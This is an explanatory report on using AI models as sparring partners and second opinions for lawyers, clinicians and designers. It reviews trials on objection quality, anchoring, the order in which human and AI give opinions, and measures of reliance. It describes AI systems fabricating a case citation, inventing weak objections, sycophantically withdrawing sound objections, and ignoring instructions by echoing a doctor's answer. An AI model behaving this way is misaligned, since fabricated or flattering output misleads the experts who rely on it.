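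For the pump-software contract, the lawyer might record, "Sign. Large claims are rare, and the £2 million policy would cover most of them. I would change my mind if the policy did not apply to this clause." She gives the AI her memo, the contract and the policy, and asks for up to four objections. The table shows invented replies.

| AI's objection | Evidence it offers | What the lawyer finds | Her answer |
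|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer may refuse to pay because the policy excludes liability the client takes on by contract | A quotation from the policy | The exclusion is there, and no exception applies | Accepts it; the policy may not cover the indemnity |
| The client would have to pay even if the utility caused the loss by ignoring a software update | A quotation from the indemnity clause | The clause covers any claim arising from the software, whoever was at fault | Accepts it; asks for an exception |
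| A court ordered a similar supplier to pay £30 million | The name of a decision | She can't find the decision in any legal database | Rejects it |
| The client is too small to support a large utility | None | The client already supports two utilities of similar size | Rejects it |

She now advises the client to sign only if the utility caps the liability at £2 million and accepts responsibility for losses it causes, and if the insurer confirms in writing that it will cover the indemnity. She notes in her log that the exclusion changed her mind, and that she rejected the £30 million case because she couldn't find it.

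The AI helped her most by sending her back to a document she already had. She could read the exclusion herself, so she didn't need to trust the AI's knowledge of insurance law.

### An AI that checks clinicians' work in Kenya

The largest tests of AI as something like a sparring partner come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read what the clinician entered in the patient's record. When she finished a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool returned a green, yellow or red signal, a reason and a suggested action. She could ignore a yellow signal but had to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

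AI Consult acts as both critic and advisor, because it responds to what the clinician has written and suggests what to do instead. It starts commenting when she enters the patient's main complaint, so it may influence her before she has formed a diagnosis. She also doesn't have to answer its objections, only acknowledge them. Penda's results therefore show what automatic criticism can do, but are only indirect evidence for the five-step procedure.

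Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians access to an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

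Most of this benefit appeared only after Penda pressed clinicians to respond. At first, clinicians who saw a red signal left the problem unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the signals. Penda then coached them and showed each one how they ranked against their peers, and the share fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% in the following weeks.

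OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it. The doctors could judge only what clinicians had written down, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 consultations. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan.

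Patients did not clearly benefit from the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but not a small improvement.

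Many people visit primary care with conditions that clear up without treatment, so better decisions may also make little difference to their recovery. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, makes this point in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Hospitalisation and death are rare in this setting, so studies of them might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect.

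The trial's most useful result for designing a sparring partner comes from a panel's review of 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since so few alerts were bad, most of the unjustified responses must have been failures to act fully on good advice. Clinicians were apparently more likely to dismiss a sound objection than to accept a bad one. Having clinicians answer each red alert in writing might help, but it would take them longer than a click.

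### Devil's advocates in groups

Groups have long asked one member to act as devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the others favour. Han and Martelaro summarise two problems with this. People often argue weakly for views they don't hold, and colleagues may come to dislike someone who keeps objecting. An AI can take the role so that no member has to risk their career or friendships by doing it.

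Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested an AI that sometimes acted as a sparring partner. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each member saw four shared facts about each candidate and two that nobody else had, so the group had to pool its information to find the best one. The AI followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It didn't know how the candidates rated.

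All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the AI and 32.6% of groups without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. This suggests that a challenger can be useful without having the answer, as long as it gets people to use information they already have. The lawyer's AI did this when it prompted her to go back to the policy.

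The AI also wrote summaries and prompted quiet members, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from arguing. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the AI had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously. Part of the gain may therefore have come from helping people agree on a candidate. The groups were also made up of three strangers, without the history and hierarchy of a real committee.

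Evidence on devil's advocates alone is less complete. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced an LLM-powered devil's advocate to groups making risk predictions. According to Han and Martelaro, the devil's advocate led groups to examine the information more carefully and could improve their decisions under the right conditions.

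An AI's dissent may also help junior staff, who often have the most to lose by disagreeing. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a study of groups with unequal power, one junior participant said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought it was better to save the energy and decide without AI if the outcome would be the same either way. A junior lawyer who doubts a partner's memo might get similar support, but only if the partner takes the AI's objections seriously.

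### Arguing with novice designers

Han and Martelaro tested an AI sparring partner on a problem with no correct answer. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, one group reflected on its work without help. Another worked through written guidance on conflicts between the people who would use or run the site. The third received two rounds of four objections from an AI, with each objection written from the point of view of someone the design might affect. All the students then revised their proposals.

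| | Reflection alone | Written guidance | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited, on average | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added, on average | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Self-rated change in design thinking, out of 7 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

The AI's objections led to specific changes. One student had planned for a chatbot to resolve residents' questions online. The AI objected that some older people might not use smartphones or computers, so the student had the chatbot record the details and redirect the conversation to the city's call centre. Another student deleted two features that gave priority to requests from the most active users, after the AI suggested that these features could turn the site into a popularity contest.

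The written guidance did almost as well as the AI on edits, and the difference could be due to chance. An organisation could therefore start with a good list of questions and see whether the AI adds anything. The AI's main advantage may be that it applies the questions to the particular proposal. One student with the written guidance said it would take a day or two to work out what the conflicts looked like.

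Han and Martelaro counted changes and asked students to rate their own work, but nobody independently judged whether the final designs were better. The students were also novices, and an experienced designer might already have thought of most of the objections. The agent did raise subjects that neither of the other groups brought up, so it could at least serve as a checklist.

### Invented objections

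An AI told to find faults will usually produce some. In *Hallucinated scepticism* (2026), the Australian lawyer Guttenbeil describes giving AI strong documents and asking it to tear them apart. Almost every time, it invented weak points instead of finding real ones. The criticism looked rigorous but did not hold up when Guttenbeil questioned it, which makes it a particular hazard for people who lack the expertise to do the same.

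This is one lawyer's account, and people aren't always the best judges of criticism of their own work. But the problem follows from the request. If an AI produces four objections to every memo, good or bad, the lawyer can't judge this memo by the number of objections. The lawyer can learn something only from the content of each objection and whether its evidence is accurate.

Other studies suggest that bad objections are common enough to matter. Of the 125 labels the design students attached to the AI's objections, 26% were "not useful" and 50% were "useful". At Penda, one clinician complained that the tool gave a red signal for prescribing injections even after the clinician had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

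The lawyer can test her sparring partner by giving it a memo that she and a colleague have already checked thoroughly. If it criticizes that memo as harshly as a draft with a known mistake, its tone is not a reliable sign of how serious a problem is. It also helps to allow the AI to say that it has no serious objection, though it may seldom do so.

### Retreat when the expert pushes back

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Meredith-Flister argues that colleagues tend to be polite about a lawyer's case and that AI won't be. Han and Martelaro, by contrast, say that language models often tend to agree. Both can be right about the same conversation, since a model may criticize a lawyer's memo because she asked it to, then withdraw a sound objection because she sounds annoyed.

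A withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the objection was bad. Suppose that when the lawyer pushes back, the AI withdraws 90% of its bad objections and 80% of its good ones. If she thought an objection had a 50% chance of being bad, its withdrawal should raise that only to 53%. If the AI withdrew only 10% of its good objections, a withdrawal should raise it to 90%. These figures are invented, but an organisation could measure the real ones by pushing back on objections it already knows to be good or bad.

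Sycophancy also makes Guttenbeil's experience harder to interpret. If the AI drops an objection when the lawyer pushes back, the objection may have been empty from the start, or the AI may have given up a good point. She can find out by going back to the evidence, for example by checking whether the exclusion is in the policy. She can also give the objection and her answer to another model, without saying which is hers, and ask which is stronger.

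### Arguments that wear down a correct expert

An expert who is right can still be talked out of her position, and each new objection adds to that risk. If every bad objection has an independent 5% chance of changing her mind, three of them have a 14% chance of doing so, and eight have a 34% chance. This is a good reason to limit the number of objections and ask for the strongest.

Sparring with an AI can lead experts to abandon correct positions, and this risk matters more for better experts because they have more correct positions to lose. Suppose a lawyer is right in 80 memos out of 100. Sparring leads her to correct half of the 20 wrong ones, but also to abandon the correct position in a tenth of the 80 right ones. She fixes ten memos and spoils eight, so she ends up with two more correct memos. At the same rates, a lawyer who starts with 90 right would fix five and spoil nine, ending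 up with four fewer.

Criticism can also stop people from proposing ideas. Han and Martelaro's students added far fewer new ideas after the written guidance than after reflecting alone. One student said that wondering whether the people affected would approve of the new ideas "brought all those ideas down". Some of those ideas may have been worth dropping, but the student abandoned them without finding out. Another student, who had received the AI's objections, felt discouraged because the AI seemed to criticise everything.

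A useful rule is that experts change a position only because of a fact or reasoning step they have checked. In the pump-software case, the lawyer changed her advice because she found the exclusion in the policy. If she had changed it because four fluent objections made her nervous, she would have had nothing to enter in her log as the reason.

### What sparring costs in time

Sparring adds work because the expert has already done the job before the AI starts. In Korom and colleagues' study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. With the tool, clinicians avoided a diagnostic error in one more visit out of every 18, which works out to about an hour of extra time per error avoided. In that same hour, they also avoided a little more than one treatment error, which makes the extra time look reasonable. In the later trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes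 with or without the tool, so the extra time may shrink once clinicians are used to it or when nobody is pressing them to resolve every alert.

How and when the AI raises objections also matters. An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda then made the feedback automatic, but found in testing that clinicians ignored the red signals when there were too many. It also found that objections came too late if the clinician had already explained the treatment to the patient, because taking that back was uncomfortable. The lawyer should likewise get the AI's objections before she tells the client to sign.

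A full round of written objections and answers would take too long for most professional work. It makes sense when a decision is hard to reverse and the expert still has time to change course. Agreeing to an unlimited indemnity is a good candidate, but signing a routine confidentiality agreement probably isn't.

### Who chooses which doubts are heard

An AI sparring partner influences what an expert reconsiders, even though sparring seems to leave authority with her. She has done her own thinking first and the AI has no vote, but if it raises the policy exclusion and never mentions the duty to report faults within 24 hours, she may spend the afternoon on insurance and leave the reporting duty as it is.

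She may also trust the untouched parts of her memo more because they survived an attack. Several of Han and Martelaro's students felt more confident because the AI had "tested" their ideas. Han and Martelaro warn that objections from an AI are no substitute for asking real residents. Their agent kept returning to a few subjects, including privacy, accessibility and reluctance to rely on automation, and couldn't show how common or important each concern was. If many firms used the same sparring partner, their lawyers might all check the same points and overlook the same problems.

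The user can also decide which doubts to exclude. The students could mark parts of their design as settled, and 11 of the 15 who worked with the AI did so. Some protected their plans to use chatbots or other AI because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks or that they could design around the problems. This left them in control but also let them shield an idea that deserved a challenge. The lawyer would make the same mistake if she told the AI to assume the insurance covers most claims.

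At Penda, the organisation's staff wrote the instructions that determined what counted as red, and they relaxed the standard for incomplete patient histories because meeting it would have changed clinicians' practice too much. During the earlier study, they also ranked clinicians by how often they left a red signal unresolved. Penda meant this as encouragement, and the alerts were mostly sound. But rejecting a mistaken alert for a good reason counted against a clinician as much as ignoring a correct one. Like the recruiting director who had to defend every departure from his system's recommendation, a clinician in that position has less authority in practice than under the formal rules.

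An organisation can leave more authority with its experts by letting them reject any objection with a brief written reason, and by reviewing a sample of those reasons instead of counting rejections. The expert can write down her biggest doubts before reading the AI's objections. If the AI's list omits one of her doubts, she knows the list is incomplete and can look further. For a decision as serious as the indemnity, she can also ask a colleague to read the contract without seeing the AI's objections, since the colleague may notice the reporting duty that she and the AI both missed.

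## Deciding whether the human or the AI gives an opinion first

When the lawyer lists her doubts about the pump-software contract before reading the AI's objections, she is using the human-first order, in which the expert records a judgement before seeing the AI's. In the AI-first order, the expert sees the AI's answer before forming her own. Sparring requires the human-first order, but an AI advisor can be used in either order.

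### How the first opinion affects the second

The order matters because of anchoring, which means that people's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they encounter. A lawyer working alone might estimate the cost of a serious claim at £3 million. If she reads the AI's estimate of £5 million first, she is likely to start from that figure and adjust it too little.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI. Both laypeople and doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect on doctors was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a language model's explanation. But when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation,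 doctors' accuracy held steady, while laypeople's fell by about 21%.

People don't always notice this influence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to judge products from Amazon. An AI summary of the customer reviews changed participants' opinions more when they read it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had a similar influence in either order. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. They were shoppers, not experts, but the same could happen when experts use AI as a tool. A lawyer who reads an AI's summary before the contract is working AI-first, even though the summary contains no recommendation.

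The expert's opinion can also anchor the AI's. When a prompt includes the expert's view, a language model's answer tends to move towards it, and sycophancy is one likely cause. For example, GPT-4o's readings of radiology reports changed when Chappidi and colleagues told it what a doctor had found. Having the expert go first therefore protects her opinion from the AI's influence, but it can allow her opinion to influence the AI's.

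Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, summarises a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate rather than cancel out. A doctor who settles on pneumonia too early might mention it in her question, receive an answer that supports it and become more confident. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians may also check an AI's output less carefully when it confirms what they already suspect.

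### Making people commit first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made an early experimental case for having the human give an opinion first. They borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where a checklist or compulsory pause interrupts a quick judgement. In an online experiment, they asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals.

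Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
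| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but when the AI was wrong they still did far worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that participants lost most of this gain by doing worse when the AI was right. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the replacement as well as the ingredient, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

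The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports interrupting people in some way but doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than a 30-second wait. People relied least on wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chooses the order by surveying its staff might pick the one that catches the fewest errors.

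### Both orders compared in a trial of 70 doctors

Everett, Bunning and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of the two orders here in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They recruited 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training, and customised GPT-4 with a long prompt. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases, taken from Goh and colleagues' trial, in which access to an ordinary chatbot had made little difference.

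The 27 doctors in the AI-first group pasted each case into the system, read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their answers. The 43 doctors in the human-first group began with ordinary reference sources and wrote down three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Then they pasted the case and their answers into the system.

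The system was supposed to analyse the case independently and then produce a synthesis of both opinions, in a table that listed each diagnosis with its source (the doctor, the AI or both) and a critique. The doctors could question the system before they kept or revised their answers. Doctors in the AI-first group could also choose to ask for the synthesis. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

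| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Human-first | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or about 90% |

Everett and colleagues give the AI's score when working alone as 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract. They also report a median of 89.5%, so 87% may be the mean and 90% the rounded median. On either figure, the difference between doctors with AI and the AI alone was not significant.

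The 75% baseline comes from the human-first group's own initial answers, so that group's gain of about seven points compares the same doctors before and after they saw the AI's opinion. Some of the gain could come from looking at each case a second time, since no group took a second look without AI.

The three-point difference between the orders was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from about 2 points in favour of human-first to 8 in favour of AI-first. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of 1 to 16. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it needs repeating, but it counts against the view that the human should always go first.

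One explanation is that anchoring on a good answer helps. Suppose a lawyer gives the right advice on whether to sign 80 contracts out of 100, the AI is right on 90, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 26 contracts, and the AI is right on 18 of those. If she follows the AI in half of their disagreements, she gets 85 right. If seeing its answer first makes her follow it in 70% of them, she gets 87 right. If the AI were right on only 60 contracts, following it in 70% of disagreements instead of half would lower her total from 70 to 66.

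GPT-4 did well on these cases, and Everett and colleagues planted no errors in its answers, so their trial provides little evidence about the effects of giving the AI's opinion first when that opinion is misleading.

The human-first order made it possible to see what the AI had changed. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors consulted the AI and fell in 12. The same count isn't possible for the AI-first group, because those doctors never recorded what they would have decided alone.

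Going first didn't take the doctors much longer. The average case took 11.5 minutes in the human-first group and 10.5 in the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to about a minute and a half and became statistically significant. The AI-first doctors weren't more passive. After submitting the case, 89% of them asked the system at least one further question, compared with 67% of the human-first group.

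### When the AI has already seen the expert's answer

The prompt told GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the team member who had run the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that the model wasn't doing this. Everett and colleagues then examined 58 encounters from two of the six cases, half with the doctor going first and half with the AI going first. They checked how often the AI's "independent" analysis contained all three diagnoses that a human-first doctor had initially written down.

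When the AI had received the doctor's list, its analysis contained all three diagnoses in 48% of encounters, compared with 3% when it had received only the case. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% and 24% of encounters, respectively.

Everett and colleagues thought of this analysis only after the trial, and it covers only two cases. A diagnosis could also appear fifth on the AI's list, which would be weak support for it. But the gap between 48% (14 of 29 encounters) and 3% (one encounter) is very unlikely to be chance. Telling the model to ignore the doctor's view evidently wasn't enough to make it do so.

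Agreement from an AI that has seen the expert's view is weak confirmation. Suppose a lawyer writes a memo concluding that her client can sign, and she is 70% sure she is right. An AI that hasn't seen the memo agrees with her in 85% of the cases where she is right and 30% of those where she is wrong. If it agrees, her confidence should rise to 87%. An AI that has read the memo might agree in 95% of the cases where she is right and 80% of those where she is wrong. Its agreement should raise her confidence only to 73%.

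With these invented figures, the AI that has read her memo objects to only 20% of her mistakes, compared with 70% for an AI that hasn't read it. But when it does object, she should take the objection almost as seriously. Her confidence should fall to 37%, compared with 33% after an objection from an AI that hasn't read the memo.

An organisation can test whether the expert's answer influences its AI system by running a set of past cases twice, once with that answer in the prompt and once without. If the AI's conclusions move towards the expert's, staff should not count its agreement as a second opinion.

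### Recording a judgement while the AI gets worse

In a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode recommends that clinicians form an assessment before they consult AI, and asks developers to build that step into their software. Bihorac describes the review alongside an experiment in which the step didn't help.

In that experiment, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording.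 The other half recorded their own classification first and could then revise it.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Recording a judgement first made no difference overall, but in the last block the human-first group got 52% correct, compared with 65% in the AI-first group. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

The accuracy of the human-first participants' initial answers did not decline significantly across the four blocks, so they were giving up correct answers after seeing wrong recommendations. Their confidence in those initial answers still fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less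 reliable.

The surprising result in the last block calls for some caution. Each block had only ten recordings, so the groups differed by little more than one recording per person. Schlicker and colleagues had also paired the sounds in that block with pictures from different recordings, as an extra sign of malfunction, which makes the result harder to interpret. And an AI in a hospital would rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 cases.

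The experiment still casts serious doubt on the idea that an expert who has written down an answer will defend it. Brode's advice gives the expert an independent judgement to compare with the AI's, but she can discard it with a click. A human-first procedure therefore also needs the rule suggested for sparring: she changes her answer only for a reason she has checked and written down. A participant who switched from "normal" to "abnormal" would then have had to describe the murmur she had missed, and might have realised that she couldn't hear one. Schlicker and colleagues didn't test this rule.

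### Recording both opinions blind

The human and the AI can also each record an opinion before seeing the other's. Bihorac proposes this as a test for hospitals thinking of buying a diagnostic tool. The doctor and the AI each record an impression of the same case, and the vendor then shows what happens when they disagree.

Some human-first procedures already keep the AI's opinion independent of the expert's. An image classifier that receives only a scan can't be influenced by the radiologist's opinion. In the experiments by Buçinca and by Schlicker, the researchers fixed the AI's recommendations in advance, so participants who committed first were comparing two independent opinions. The results show that independence doesn't guarantee a good decision once the expert sees both answers. Withholding the expert's opinion from the AI is an extra precaution that matters for language models, because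 experts usually consult them by typing in what they think.

For the indemnity, a colleague could open a new conversation, give the AI the contract and the insurance policy, ask whether the client should sign and why, and save the answer without showing it to the lawyer. Meanwhile, the lawyer writes down her recommendation, her main reason and how sure she is. They then compare the two answers. The question needs careful wording, because "Is this indemnity too risky to sign?" reveals which way she is leaning. Her notes, or an earlier conversation that the system can still draw on, would also reveal this.

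The comparison shows the lawyer which contracts to study closely. If she is right on 80 of 100 contracts, the AI is right on 90, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 26. She can study those 26, and only two of the 74 answers they agree on are wrong. But experts and AI often work from the same documents and can miss the same things. If both were wrong on the same eight contracts, they would agree on 86, and about one in 11 of those shared answers would be wrong without the comparison revealing which ones.

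When the opinions differ, the lawyer should look for a fact that would settle the matter, such as whether the policy excludes liability that the client takes on by contract. If no fact settles it, she can give both opinions to a colleague without saying which is the AI's. Afterwards she can use the AI as a sparring partner by asking it to attack her memo. She has to get the AI's own opinion first, because it can't give a blind opinion in a conversation that already contains her memo.

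If the expert already gives an opinion first, this arrangement takes only a few more minutes, because the expert does the same work and the AI produces its opinion quickly. It is usually the better choice for getting a second opinion from a language model.

### Choosing an order

| Order | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The AI has a better record than the expert on this kind of case, or there is no time for a separate judgement | The expert follows a wrong answer, and nobody can tell what she would have decided alone |
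| Human-first, with the expert's answer shown to the AI | Sparring, or checking a finished draft | The AI agrees too easily, and the expert mistakes this for confirmation |
| Both blind, then compare | A second opinion on a serious decision, or a trial of a new AI | Both make the same error, or the expert drops a correct answer when she sees the AI's |

Having the AI give its opinion first requires the strongest evidence about the AI, because the benefit depends on the AI being right more often than the expert when they disagree. Good average accuracy isn't enough to show this. A hospital whose AI is excellent on common conditions and poor on rare ones could use the AI-first order for the common ones, but only if staff can tell which kind of case they have before they see the AI's answer.

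The human-first and blind orders require an expert who can form a judgement worth recording. A trainee who guesses may anchor on her guess. These orders are also better when the expert knows something the AI doesn't, such as what the client told her on the phone, because she can weigh it before the AI's answer draws her attention elsewhere.

None of the experiments by Everett, Schlicker or Buçinca involved real patients or clients. Everett and colleagues call their findings exploratory and ask for studies in clinics. Their doctors received the history, examination and test results in writing, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. An AI that suggests a diagnosis at the start of a visit could influence what evidence the doctor collects, and experiments with written cases can't measure that effect.

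The experiments were also short. A doctor may think hard about an initial answer during a one-hour trial but, after six months, type the first plausible diagnosis just to see the AI's. A department that has doctors answer first could check whether their initial answers become shorter, faster or less accurate over time. It could also randomize the order in routine cases where either order is acceptable, and compare the final decisions with patient outcomes.

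## Measuring who really decides

When experts write down an answer before they see the AI's, an organisation can measure how often the AI changes their decisions and whether the changes are for the better. It can't learn either from the rules on formal authority.

### What to record

For each case, an audit needs the expert's first judgement, the AI's answer, the final decision and, once known, the right answer. For the pump-software contract, the lawyer's first three entries might be "sign", "don't sign without a cap" and "sign only with a cap". The insurer could later supply part of the right answer by confirming whether the policy covers the indemnity. It also helps to record the lawyer's confidence before and after she sees the AI's answer, because an AI that agrees with her can make her surer without changing her answer.

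Unless an organisation records a person's judgement before they see the AI's advice, it can count only how often the final decision matches the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when the person already agreed with the AI. Of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 therefore recorded a judgement before showing the advice.

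Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists while their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned which flags to trust, or they may have stopped looking as hard, and the rejection rate alone can't distinguish between the two. The rate also varied widely between radiologists, with some rejecting half of the flags and others accepting nearly all of them.

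### The eight reliance patterns

The expert's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call these combinations reliance patterns and write each as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 011, for example, the expert was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the final decision was right. The table lists the patterns with the counts from two of the medical studies they analysed.

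| Pattern | Expert at first | AI | Final decision | Name | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 21 | 540 |
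| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 238 | 251 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 82 | 1,126 |

The digits are easier to work with than the names, some of which are confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance", for example, sounds like a fault, but it means that the expert dropped a wrong answer for the AI's right one. Patterns 101, 100, 011 and 010 matter most for an audit, because only the expert or only the AI was right, and the final decision shows whose answer prevailed.

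### Two groups of doctors with the same final say

The knee data come from an experiment in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). Twelve Italian radiologists looked for damage in knee scans and recorded a diagnosis. They then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, and could revise their diagnosis.

The colorectal data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 21 endoscopists watched 504 videos of growths in the bowel, first without an AI's diagnosis and later with one from a real medical device. They judged whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. Laboratory analysis of the tissue supplied the right answer.

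The doctors had the final say in both studies. Their final diagnosis matched the AI's in 71% of the knee readings and, by the same measure, 85% of the colorectal ones, so the two groups look fairly similar on agreement alone. But in 94% of the matching knee readings, the radiologist had already given that answer before seeing the AI's.

The difference is much larger in the cases where the clinicians and the AI disagreed. In the radiology study, the final answer followed the AI in 67 of 507 disagreements (13%). In the colorectal study, it did so in 1,367 of 2,572 (53%). The AI therefore had far more real authority over the endoscopists' decisions than over the radiologists', although the formal arrangement was the same.

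Two rates show whether that authority was deserved. The switch rate is how often experts adopt the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. The yield rate is how often they give way to the AI when they were right and it was wrong.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 46 of 284 (16%) | 827 of 1,078 (77%) |
| Yield rate | 21 of 223 (9%) | 540 of 1,494 (36%) |
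| Expert alone, correct | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone, correct | 80% | 73% |
| Expert with AI, correct | 77% | 80% |

Research papers often call the switch rate "relative AI reliance" and one minus the yield rate "relative self-reliance". *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the idea behind the yield rate as a way to measure automation bias, because it isolates mistakes the person would not have made alone.

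Neither rate is much use by itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of how well people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. A radiologist who always ignored the AI would score zero on both rates, which is perfect for the yield rate but useless for the switch rate. Someone who followed it at random half the time would score about 50% on both. The gap between the rates shows how well people tell good advice from bad, and it was 7 percentage points for the radiologists and 41 for the endoscopists.

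The endoscopists seem to have managed this by watching whether the AI's diagnosis stayed steady from one frame of the video to the next, which they took as a sign of confidence. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% of the time if it seemed very unsure. Their impression was sound, since the AI was right in 91% of the cases where it seemed very confident and 67% of those where it seemed very unsure.

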